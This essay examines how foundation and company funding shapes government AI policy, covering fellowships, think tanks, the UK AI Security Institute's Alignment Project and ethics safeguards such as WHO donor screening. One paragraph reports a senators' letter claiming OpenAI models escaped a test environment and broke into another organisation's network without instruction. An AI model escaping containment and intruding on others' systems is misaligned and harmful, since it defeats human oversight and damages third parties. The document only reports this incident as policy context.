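If Open Philanthropy did change the agenda in 2023, it may have done so more through think tanks than through fellows. It gave CSET and RAND at least $112.5 million between 2019 and mid-2023, more than seven times the roughly $15 million linked in records to Horizon's start. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risk. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said the testimony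 from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND said its rules stop funders from influencing its findings.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on catastrophic risks would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, argued that Congress has little time for technology and might act only once before moving on, which gives a large advantage to whoever frames the problem first. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. A research organisation with hundreds of staff can do that, but it is harder for a Senate office with one person on technology.

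Venkatasubramanian's argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that work on other AI issues was displaced. Biden's October 2023 order covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous capabilities, so catastrophic risk did not displace those subjects in the order. Politico did not identify a bill or hearing on present harms that a host office had dropped. Dropped work leaves few records, but comparing the host offices' hearings, letters and bills before and after they took a fellow would be a start.

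Raji also thought that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. But Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the largest developers and spare smaller ones. Levine's argument is sound if the rules apply only to very expensive models, but a company that hopes to build its first such model would still face a new barrier. Altman supported licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic, one of the two companies with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, was therefore publicly against a policy that would supposedly benefit it.

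By 2026 officials had reasons of their own to worry about losing control of AI. In August five Democratic senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into another organisation's network without being instructed to. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian had called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it makes that description harder to defend, and it would have attracted attention in Congress with or without foundation-paid fellows.

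### Who wanted chip controls?

The timing casts doubt on the claim that Horizon's fellows put chip controls on the agenda. The first Trump administration had already restricted the supply of advanced chips to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Biden's broad controls followed in October 2022, when Horizon's programme was just beginning. Later fellows could still have helped officials tighten, defend or enforce the policy.

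The case that CSET and RAND had influence is stronger. Buchanan worked on the export controls from inside the White House, and in October 2023 Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls", though a chief executive speaking to staff has some reason to exaggerate. Even if Matheny was right, supplying analysis for a policy that officials already want is closer to subsidizing their work than to capturing them.

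Many others wanted the controls without a foundation's encouragement, including national security hawks, who saw them as a way to slow China's military use of AI. While Banks's office hosted its fellow, it worked with Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Those letters came before the GAIN AI Act, so Banks was interested in the subject before the bill, though perhaps not before the fellowship.

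Anthropic had a commercial reason to support chip controls, which make it harder for Chinese rivals to train competing models. Nvidia sells the chips, so it had the opposite interest. The policy therefore helped some American technology companies at the expense of others, which is hard to reconcile with Cruz's account of a single industry controlling the government.

The second Trump administration provides another test. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, the current director of OSTP, as a Horizon board member in 2023. Horizon also works with conservative groups. According to Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), it ran a policy workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, which has its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Yet in 2025 the administration withdrew a Biden rule on chip exports, even though Anthropic had urged it to keep the controls.

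In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). People in this network had supported export controls on chips, and the same policy tool had become a serious problem for the company they supposedly wanted to help. The order is poor evidence that fellows served Anthropic's interests, though it does not prove that they had no influence.

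The GAIN AI Act is easier to investigate because it involves one office, one bill and a few staff. Dated drafts would show whether Banks's staff began work before the fellow arrived and who wrote the main provisions. Banks's earlier statements on chips could help show whether he would have given an extra staffer the same job if a donor had left that choice to his office.

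## Foundation money in government AI safety institutes

In the best-documented case of donor money in a government AI safety institute, the donations mainly fund research outside government. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top specialists into government on lower salaries than private companies pay. Because AISI can recruit such people itself, it needs donor-funded fellows less than a Senate office does. Donors instead contribute to its Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and control (stopping them from doing harm even if they try to).

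The fund opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had picked 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, whose founder's money also helped pay White House staff, and companies whose models AISI tests. Foundations might therefore steer the research, and the companies might gain influence over AISI.

### Who paid for the Alignment Project

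The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, names the coalition's backers but gives the size of only one contribution, £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, states that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would provide up to £5 million in computing credits.

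| Type of backer | Names | Disclosed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public research bodies | AISI, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | None |
| Charities and philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | None |
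| Investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |
| Companies | OpenAI, AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in credits from AWS |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added in February. If the total counts the AWS credits at face value, OpenAI and AWS could account for as much as 39%, excluding anything from Anthropic or Microsoft. That would leave £16.4 million from the other 14 backers. The announcements don't state the foundations' share or AISI's, so the foundations might have given most of this amount or very little. Coefficient Giving is not listed as a backer under its own name.

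Much of the money also seems to stay under the control of the funder that gave it. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, reports that two of its researchers' projects in the Alignment Project were funded by the Canadian safety institute's own research programme, which CIFAR runs. Recipients sign an agreement with "the funder(s)", and a company may get an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant. This arrangement is looser than a pooled fund, so each backer may have more control over its own contribution and less over everyone else's.

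AISI does not depend on this money to operate. DSIT, the science department that AISI belongs to, planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The whole £27 million fund equals 41% of the 2025–26 budget, but public bodies supplied part of it and projects can last up to two years. OpenAI's contribution equals about 8% of one year's budget. HM Treasury then announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, more than 20 times what OpenAI had given (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

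### How the fund chose topics and projects

AISI published the list of topics as *Our priority research areas*. It starts with two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It then divides these into problems for particular disciplines. In a version for the online forum LessWrong, AISI explained that some subjects had more detail because its own teams and their collaborators had worked on them, so many of the questions concerned debate. In this training method, AI systems play an argument game that honest answers are supposed to win. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed it.

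The list therefore reflects the interests of AISI's staff more obviously than those of any donor. Applicants could propose other ideas, and AISI referred them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control. Only one of these three organisations was a backer, and its priorities reached applicants directly through its list.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describe how selection was supposed to work. The numbers in the table come from AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

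| Step | Who decided | Applications left | Stated role for backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and background checks | AISI and its partners | Not published | They could remove applicants who failed the background checks |
| First review, on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability | AISI's researchers | 101 of more than 800 | None |
| Three or four weeks of revision | Each applicant, with help from an AISI researcher | 101 | None |
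| Final assessment | A separate panel made recommendations and a selection board decided | 60 | Each could score applications by its own criteria |

About 700 applications were eliminated before the final assessment and 41 during it. AISI's researchers therefore made most of the decisions before the guidance allowed backers to score any proposals. The timetable gave the researchers only a week between the deadline and the results to review 800 proposals, though AISI may have extended it.

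Backers could still have influenced the final selection. The documents don't give any backer a veto over the whole list, but a backer that scores applications by its own criteria and funds its own choices has little need for one. The guidance doesn't name the final panel's members, so outsiders can't check whether any of them work for a backer.

Applicants also had to let AISI and its partners process the information in their forms, so an AI company among the partners could in principle see unpublished ideas early in a field where it does its own research. The project receives a royalty-free licence to use whatever the recipients invent and can pass that licence on to others.

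Publication terms were less settled. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Most academic grants probably cause no trouble. But before starting work that might show a backer's safety method fails, a researcher would want a written guarantee of the right to publish.

### Who advises the fund

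Seven outside experts guide the fund's direction, according to AISI. Five work at universities: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, Shafi Goldwasser at Berkeley, Andrea Lincoln at Boston University and Marcelo Mattar at New York University. The others are Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind.

Several advisers on AISI's list have ties to donors or AI companies. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, though the list omits his seat, and OpenAI became a backer of the fund in 2026. Redwood has received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system designed to be safe. Schmidt Sciences, a backer of the fund, was an early donor to LawZero. AISI highlighted three of its 60 grants, the first of them for LawZero's project.

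These connections don't show that anyone received a grant as a favour. The selection documents give the advisers no role in judging applications, and AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Before the fund opened, AISI's alignment team had also said that Bengio's approach had a similar goal to its own. In such a small field, many of the people qualified to give advice also want grants. AISI could partly address the problem by publishing which advisers and reviewers stepped aside from which decisions.

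### Had AISI already chosen alignment?

AISI's plans from before July 2025 are unusually good evidence of what it wanted to do without the donors. In March 2025, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described the institute as "especially excited about funding research" on alignment methods, ways to evaluate them and the use of AI to automate alignment work. AISI had recently opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

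AISI's *Our Research Agenda* was more detailed. It made alignment and control two of AISI's three areas of research on solutions, and it listed grants as a way to bring in outside researchers. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates the agenda to 6 May, 12 weeks before the fund opened. On 7 May, AISI's alignment team posted a plan to break alignment into smaller problems, find experts who had never worked on it and pay them to start. This plan closely matches what the Alignment Project did.

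One stated purpose of the May agenda was to "motivate support and funding across this research field", so AISI seems to have sought donors for a plan it already had. Its core budget was also secure before the launch. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the June spending review had given it £240 million.

Private talks between AISI and donors could weaken this evidence. A coalition of this size takes time to assemble, so AISI had probably spoken to some backers by May, and perhaps by March. Donors might also have influenced AISI much earlier, through the field from which it hired. Its senior recruits include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where alignment was an established subject, and these recruits would have needed little persuasion to fund alignment research. Still, the published record suggests that donors joined AISI's existing programme rather than giving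 it a new one.

Schmidt Sciences funds similar research of its own, which would explain why it joined. Its support is consistent with the selection effect.

The donors may have changed the scale of the work more than its subject. Alignment Project grants normally went up to £1 million, five times the Challenge Fund's limit. If outside donors had supplied the full £27 million over two years, they would have added £13.5 million a year to AISI's £60 million. This overstates their share, because public bodies also contributed. Even so, by the offsetting formula, the restriction would have changed the balance of AISI's work only if AISI had wanted to spend less than about 18% of the combined money on alignment and control.

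The May agenda covered 11 research areas, including alignment and control, but gave no budget for any. An even split would give those two 18%, so even on this pessimistic assumption there would be little or no distortion. If the only outside money were OpenAI's £5.6 million and the full AWS credits, the threshold would fall to 8%. These calculations assume that AISI could move its own money to other subjects, which is harder once it has hired alignment specialists.

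The fund may have had a larger effect on universities. It received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and AISI wanted to attract people who had never considered alignment. Even the 740 or so teams that won nothing spent time thinking about it. If critics are right that foundation money draws attention away from discrimination or fraud, some of that shift may have happened in economics and computer science departments and would not appear in AISI's budget.

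### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. AISI later announced on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI did not give a reason there. Backers may have declined to give more, or staff may have had enough to do with 60 projects already under way. A general lack of public money is a less obvious explanation, given the £120 million the Treasury announced in October. The new academic grants will be a useful comparison if they cover all of AISI's research areas and use only public money. A large share for alignment would strengthen the case that AISI wanted this work anyway, while a sharp fall in that share would suggest that the donors had kept it going.

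### The American and Canadian versions

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, worked with a foundation on this subject two years before AISI did. In 2023 it opened a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and the first awards that year totalled $10.9 million. The call for proposals excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly as a side effect of improving their performance. Funders concerned about catastrophe care about this distinction because research that improves performance may also lead to dangerous systems sooner.

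The NSF's budget was then nearly $10 billion a year, so the programme could barely affect the agency's overall priorities, but it mattered much more within the small field of AI safety. From 2019, the NSF also ran a programme of the same size with Amazon on fairness in AI. The two partnerships suggest that the agency had no fixed view of which AI problem should come first, and that partners helped determine which specialised programmes it opened. Internal plans from before each partnership would show whether the agency or the donor proposed the subject.

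In Canada, some of the money goes from the government to a charity. The government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and CIFAR, a charity, manages part of its research. Because CIFAR is spending public money on a subject the government chose, its choice of researchers is more of a concern than a donor's conditions. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) advertised the Alignment Project on CIFAR's website within a week of the project's launch. Four Canadian researchers won support. By joining this British fund, Canada got AISI's topics and reviewers along with the applicants, so another government's institute may have had more influence than any foundation on what Canada funded.

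The proposed charity for NIST would bring private money closer to the testing of AI models. It could support the agency's own scientists, whereas the Alignment Project mostly pays outsiders. Donors' influence would depend largely on whether they could limit their gifts to one type of risk. Companies whose models NIST tests might also want to contribute, and helping to pay the testers would be a more serious conflict of interest than funding university research.

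### Meta's fellows in Whitehall

Britain has already let an AI company pay for specialists inside government. In July 2025, the same month the Alignment Project opened, the government announced a fellowship funded by a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. The fellows would spend a year in government from January 2026, building open-source AI tools for public services and national security.

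Meta's grant was less than a seventh of OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, but it placed fellows inside government. At the time, Meta released its main AI models openly, so it stood to gain if officials got used to building with open models. The fellows' tools could also save public money and reduce dependence on any one supplier, including Meta, because the government can run and change open software itself. Meta's commercial interest makes its motives easier to guess than a foundation's, but it doesn't make the fellows' work less useful.

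The fellowship was meant to help officials use AI, not to test or regulate Meta's models, which limits the conflict of interest. The conflict would be much more serious if a fellow wrote the rules for open models or advised a department on which supplier to choose.

### When tested companies help to pay

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft support the Alignment Project, and AISI also works with them on safety. In 2026 AISI published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it called one of the strongest models it had tested. In May it announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards, three months after Microsoft joined the fund. An institute could go easier on a company that pays for one of its programmes, perhaps by softening a report or delaying bad news.

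The disclosed sums give it little reason to do so. If OpenAI withdrew, AISI would lose part of a grant programme for outsiders but none of the £60 million a year the government planned to give it. AISI also had close relations with these companies before they contributed money. By May 2025 it described itself as an "independent technical partner to labs" and had tested early versions of a safeguard that Anthropic was developing.

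The companies have a good reason to pay even if they want nothing from the testers, because they need reliable ways to control their own products. The government also called trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption in its launch announcement. Public bodies are therefore helping to pay for research that AI companies would find commercially valuable. This subsidy to the companies is as reasonable a concern as the one critics raise, that companies are subsidising the government.

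AISI has publicly answered concerns about influence mostly by describing its procedures. The science department funds the institute itself, and AISI leads the Alignment Project. Researchers who help applicants don't sit on the final panel, which AISI says avoids bias towards projects they have supported. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, presented the company's gift as support for independence, saying the field needs separate teams to test "different assumptions and approaches".

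These rules are sensible for awarding grants, but they address conflicts of interest in grant applications rather than in model tests. AISI could answer the second concern more directly by confirming that staff who evaluate a company's models have no part in raising money from it. It could also publish the amount each company gives.

Companies have a much stronger hold over AISI through access to their models than through their donations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that neither company would let AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A month later, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path"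 as calls for regulation grew.

If the companies did refuse, their support for the Alignment Project had not secured their continued cooperation. AISI would have a reason to keep them happy even if they had never given it money, because it can't do its main job without new models to test. Returning OpenAI's £5.6 million would not reduce that dependence, but a legal right to test models would largely remove it.

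Company support for a newer government project is much larger. The October 2026 package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only on those companies' products. If both companies withdrew, the lab would lose up to two-thirds of its announced support, counting the credits at face value.

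## Rules meant to protect independence, and how well they work

Legislators wrote most of the rules on private money in government to stop officials from enriching themselves. But a foundation that pays for AI specialists usually wants the government to take a subject more seriously, and officials can do that without gaining financially. Rules that work well against bribery may therefore do little to keep a donor from shaping the government's agenda.

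### Outside pay in federal agencies

The main American limit is section 209 of the federal criminal code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), which bars executive branch employees from taking a salary, or a supplement to one, from anyone but the US government for doing their jobs. Whoever pays the money also commits an offence. The rule blocks private salary top-ups, the simplest way to buy an official's loyalty.

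The exceptions to section 209 still allow donors to pay many people who work in government. The section does not apply to people who work for the government without government pay, or to "special Government employees", a category for short-term appointees. If an agency pays a specialist $150,000 a year and a foundation adds $50,000, both the foundation and the specialist have broken the law. If the agency pays nothing and the foundation pays the full $200,000, section 209 does not apply, even though the specialist now depends on the donor for their entire salary.

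Graduate School USA's *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations*, a guide to federal budget law, explains that paying federal salaries with private money is improper unless a statute allows it, because the money adds to the budget Congress set. Congress made one such exception in 2002, when it allowed company employees to keep their private pay while working in an agency under an official exchange programme.

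The exceptions listed in section 209 don't mention the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which has its own rules for people on loan from universities and non-profits. GAO (1989), Congress's auditor, suggested that Congress reassess and clarify the main purpose of these loans. Congress never did, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation. Without an agreed purpose, an auditor can't easily call any particular assignment a misuse of the law. Ben Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that his loan to the White House broke no rule. He may well be right, but that doesn't answer critics who object to a donor's influence over policy.

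### Gifts to an agency

Federal law also restricts gifts to individual officials. They may not accept anything from people who do business with their agency, seek action from it or are regulated by it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Receipt of Gifts by Federal Employees in the Executive Branch*. Separate rules apply to gifts made to the agency itself, and Congress has authorized many agencies to accept such gifts.

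The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch, can also accept gifts. It had asked for this authority to help fund its training work, but a 1996 law allowed it to use gifts for any of its activities, as the office explained in the Federal Register (2003). Congress required it to write rules to prevent conflicts of interest and the appearance of them.

The resulting rules are a useful model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for acceptance*, the office must refuse a gift that earns the donor a privilege, commits public money the office does not have, or requires work unrelated to the office's mission. The regulations also direct staff to examine the original source of a gift offered by an intermediary. This would be particularly helpful for AI fellowships, where the money may pass through two or three organisations. The office can also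 decline a gift that breaks no rule.

Suppose a government AI testing office adopted the same conditions, and a foundation offered it $1 million to study whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. The work fits the office's mission, the donor gets no special privilege, and the grant requires no extra public money. The office could accept, even if it had ranked the subject ninth out of ten in priority. Such conditions stop donors from drawing an office into work outside its mandate, but they don't stop donors from changing its priorities within that mandate, which is where most agenda capture happens.

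Congress can intervene when it objects to a particular appeal for donations. *Authority to solicit gifts*, a legal opinion on agency fundraising, describes a notice the Commerce Department published asking for donations to one of its programmes. Congress responded by barring such requests for that programme wherever they would create a conflict of interest. The restriction did not address a donor's power to choose which programme would grow.

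### Fellows in Congress

Section 209 covers only the executive branch, so Congress has its own rules. In 1977 the House of Representatives banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that supplements a member's official budget. A House commission had concluded that a "wall" should separate private money from official funds, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022).

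A House ethics panel ruled that donated work was no different from donated cash, but it made an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and do not give special interests an undue advantage. AI fellowships do not fit this exception easily, because their supporters promote them largely as a remedy for the government's shortage of experts. As a fellow becomes more useful to an office, it gets harder to argue that the fellow's education is the main benefit.

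The House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) also lets members choose their fellows but bars them from raising money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices. The sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing. A fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except through what the fellow learns. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may spend a year with the Science Committee if she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company.

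That example is straightforward because the company sells drugs, whereas a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe has nothing to sell. If its fellow drafts a bill on that subject, the foundation earns no money, so under a narrow reading it has not benefited. Under a broad reading it has, because it wanted the bill, but that reading would prevent most AI fellows from working on AI. The manual does not settle the question, so each office can choose the narrow reading.

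Enforcement is also weak. Fellows on outside salaries are not House employees, and the House technically cannot enforce its rules against them. The House Ethics Committee recommends that offices make them follow the rules anyway. Senate Rule 41, by contrast, requires outsiders who work full-time in an office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

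The cases in the House manual mostly concern informal advisers. One member admitted that a former chief of staff had managed the member's schedule and given advice for 18 months after resigning, and the committee treated this as a significant violation. In another case, the committee objected to an "informal advisor" partly because the work was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. An organisation with a curriculum and a selection process can meet that requirement more easily than a lone volunteer, even though the organisation may have far more money and a much clearer policy aim.

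### Why the rules look for personal gain

Personal gain is relatively easy to define and prove, because a secret payment leaves a bank record and no official has a legitimate reason to take one. Improper influence on priorities is harder to identify, because governments routinely change priorities and outsiders often persuade officials with good arguments. A rule against working with anyone who has strong views on AI risk would exclude many of the people who understand it.

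A fellow might own no shares in AI companies, have no job waiting at one and sincerely believe that catastrophic misuse is the most urgent problem. The fellow's pay falls under an exception, and the foundation expects no profit. This arrangement would pass every check, yet a three-person office may now spend a quarter of its time on a subject the foundation chose.

To address this problem, a rule would have to cover who picked the fellow's subject and whether the office could have assigned the fellow to something else. Both facts are fairly easy to find in a written agreement, so reviewers would not need to guess at anyone's motives.

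### Screening donors

In May 2016 WHO's member states adopted the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which covers foundations, companies, charities and universities. WHO must examine who a donor is and what risks it brings before accepting money. It refuses to deal with the tobacco and arms industries, and it applies the rules for companies to any foundation that business interests control. The member states also asked for criteria that would keep staff lent by foundations out of managerial and sensitive posts and limit each loan to two years.

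Screening can keep out donors with an obvious commercial conflict, but it does much less to limit the influence of a respectable foundation that earmarks large grants for its own priorities. In January 2017, WHO's executive board admitted the Gates Foundation into official relations, despite protests from campaign groups about its investments. The foundation was already by far WHO's largest private donor, and the framework did not require it to loosen its earmarks.

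Donors can also support WHO indirectly through the WHO Foundation, a separate charity founded in 2020. It raises money for WHO from wealthy individuals and companies, including sources that WHO cannot easily accept money from itself. Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025) report in *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* that the charity's gift policy excludes tobacco and firearms manufacturers but does not mention fossil fuel companies or makers of alcohol, sugary drinks or vapes. An early donation from Nestlé, which sells infant formula, drew protests, and the charity later refused further money from the company. WHO's own screening is less effective if donors can give to a partner with looser rules.

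### Naming donors

Maani and colleagues also studied whether the WHO Foundation publicly names its donors. In June 2024 they collected the donation lists it had published for May 2020 to December 2023. They grouped the donors by industry, recorded each gift's purpose, and added up the money from donors the foundation did not name.

| Period | Donations disclosed | From unnamed donors | Unnamed share |
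|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | $28.2 million | $9.6 million | 33.9% |
| 2022 | $38.4 million | $27.9 million | 72.7% |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | $14.0 million | 87.1% |
| Whole period | $82.8 million | $51.6 million | 62.3% |

Most of the hidden money came in large gifts, and unnamed gifts above $100,000 made up 48% of the total. The researchers graded the charity from A to E on a scale that the news site openDemocracy uses for British think tanks. They raised the scale's threshold for a large gift from £5,000 to $100,000. The charity's grade fell from B in the first period to D in 2022 and 2023.

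The B grade is slightly uncertain because large gifts from unnamed donors in the first period are 16.8% of donations in the article's text but 9.6% in its table. The lower figure matches the table's dollar amounts and fits a B better. The two D grades are secure because in both years the charity did not name the donors of far more than half of the money. All the totals are approximate because the donation lists are not audited accounts.

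The charity's chief executive told the Associated Press in 2023 that some donors want anonymity because other fundraisers would otherwise pursue them. This is a reasonable concern for someone who gives $500 to a disaster appeal. It is less persuasive for the unnamed donor who gave more than $11 million for the charity's running costs in 2023, because that gift made up over two-thirds of its income that year. Staff may know exactly which donor they can't risk upsetting, but the public has no way to check.

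When the charity launched, its founder promised to pass on money as flexibly as possible. Instead, nearly $40 million of the $82.8 million went to the charity's own operations, and much of the rest was for particular appeals, such as Ukraine or Covid vaccines. Meta, which owns Facebook, supported WHO's work on communications and digital health, where it has an obvious interest. Outsiders can question that support only because the charity named Meta as the donor.

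WHO publishes the name of every contributor and the purpose of each gift, but the share of its funding that was earmarked barely changed over a decade of published accounts. Disclosure lets other people object to a donor's influence, but it limits that influence only if someone with power over the budget acts on what they learn.

### Stepping aside

Recusal rules require officials to stay out of decisions in which they have a private interest. The National Science Foundation is a good test of these rules because it borrows so many scientists from the universities it funds. In December 2016 it had 171 staff on assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), including the heads of five of its seven research directorates and 20 of its 29 divisions, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017).

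The NSF had sensible rules for borrowed scientists. They had to give up leadership of their NSF grants before they arrived and could not handle proposals from their home universities. For a year after leaving, they had to let someone else negotiate with the agency on their behalf. The grants database showed a warning when anyone opened a file on which they had a known conflict, and the auditors found only one borrowed scientist for whom the agency had failed to set up the warning.

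Staff could click past the software's conflict-of-interest warning. When the auditors asked three scientists on loan to open files they were supposed to avoid, all three were visibly uncomfortable but were able to open them. One ran the division that had funded her own research and could read the confidential reviews of her proposal. The software also would not have stopped an official with a conflict from recommending a grant.

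The auditors also found that three borrowed scientists had submitted new proposals in 2014 while still working at the agency, despite a rule against it. The agency funded two, for $329,667 and $783,506. Its lawyers considered two of the proposals to be continuations of earlier work, which the rules allow, though the proposals did not mention any earlier work. These cases show weak controls but do not prove that anyone rigged an award. When the auditors asked the agency to reconsider access to the files, it replied that the risk was too low to justify a change.

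Better software would fix most of this, but recusal would still miss a donor's effect on the agenda because it applies to one decision at a time. A scientist on loan to government who must stay out of decisions on a former university's proposal can still argue for a new programme in the field that university specialises in. If the scientist believes in the field and stands to gain nothing, there may be no conflict to declare.

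Foundations have similar rules for their own staff. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* examined five large American foundations and found that these rules do not always cover the endowment or appointments to the board. In 2010 the trust that holds the Gates Foundation's endowment owned more than 15 million shares in Coca-Cola and 9.4 million in McDonald's. A grant officer who owned Coca-Cola shares could step aside from a decision about sugary drinks, but a foundation whose endowment holds them can avoid the conflict only by selling the shares or turning down the work.

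The same article quotes a broader definition that WHO used for its malaria partnership. Under that definition, a conflict can exist when someone's obligations in one role impair their judgement in another, even if nobody does anything improper. It could cover a fellow who expects to return to the sponsoring organisation, whether or not the sponsor has a financial interest. Few people on loan to a government would be free of conflict by this standard, so it is more useful for deciding who needs supervision than whom to exclude.

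### Money without conditions

The most direct protection against earmarks is unearmarked money. WHO has asked donors for more of it for years, but the response has been poor. In the figures that Iwunna and colleagues compiled, fully flexible gifts fell to $148 million in 2016–17 before recovering. Over the decade to 2020–21, gifts for specific projects grew by roughly $70 for every $1 increase in fully flexible gifts. Gifts for broad themes are a reasonable compromise because WHO can choose the projects within each theme.

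Donors have understandable reasons for withholding flexible money. Iwunna and colleagues cite interviews with 20 current and former WHO staff, who described donors' preference for concrete, measurable results. A development minister can tell voters how many children a vaccine grant reached, but would find it much harder to say what a contribution to WHO's general budget achieved. Iwunna and colleagues therefore recommend studying why donors attach conditions, rather than just repeating the request for flexible money.

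They also cite the researcher Baumann's argument that avoiding a "toxic level" of earmarked money may matter more than securing a minimum of core funding. A public body could avoid that level by limiting the earmarked money it accepts for each subject. The threshold in the offsetting model provides a natural limit. Enforcing such a limit would require WHO to turn down money, which is painful for a health agency.

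Pooling donors' money is a weaker protection, as the Schmidt Futures funding at the White House and the scoring rights of the Alignment Project's backers show. It protects the recipient best when no donor can tell which salary or project its money supports.

### Replacing donors with members' fees

In May 2022, WHO's member states approved a plan to raise their fees from $957 million to $2,182 million by 2028–29. This would increase the share of the base budget covered by fees from 22% to 50%, measured against the 2022–23 budget. An independent panel on pandemics had recommended that fees cover two-thirds of the base budget, and WHO's oversight committee had suggested that they could cover up to all of it.

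The member states kept to the plan at first, approving a 20% increase for 2024–25 and another 20% for 2026–27, which would bring the fees to about $1,378 million. But if nobody made up the 23% that the United States used to owe, WHO would collect about $1,062 million, only 11% more than before the increases began, and inflation would have offset much of that gain.

This would cover about 25% of the reduced base budget of $4.2 billion, or 33% if other countries did replace the American share. Part of the apparent progress in either case comes from the budget cuts, since the same fees cover a larger share of a smaller budget. In the 25% case, the remaining members would have to more than double their payments to reach the original target of $2,182 million.

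Even if the plan fully succeeded, donors would keep considerable power, because it covers only the base budget, which excludes polio eradication and emergency appeals. Fees of $2.182 billion would have supplied about a third of WHO's total budget of $6.7 billion in 2022–23. Still, WHO's members can spend the fees however they choose, so the plan addresses earmarking more directly than screening or disclosure does.

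A national AI office has an easier task than WHO because it needs only one legislature to pay for a few posts, while WHO needs nearly 200 governments to agree.

### Matching safeguards to channels

The table shows how far each safeguard could help a public body keep control of its agenda.

| Safeguard | Direct grant | Placed fellow | Pooled fund | Free technical help | Separate charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
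| Limits on outside pay | No help | Stops salary top-ups, but has exceptions for fellows | No help | Helps only where the rules also cover donated work | Helps only if the charity pays staff |
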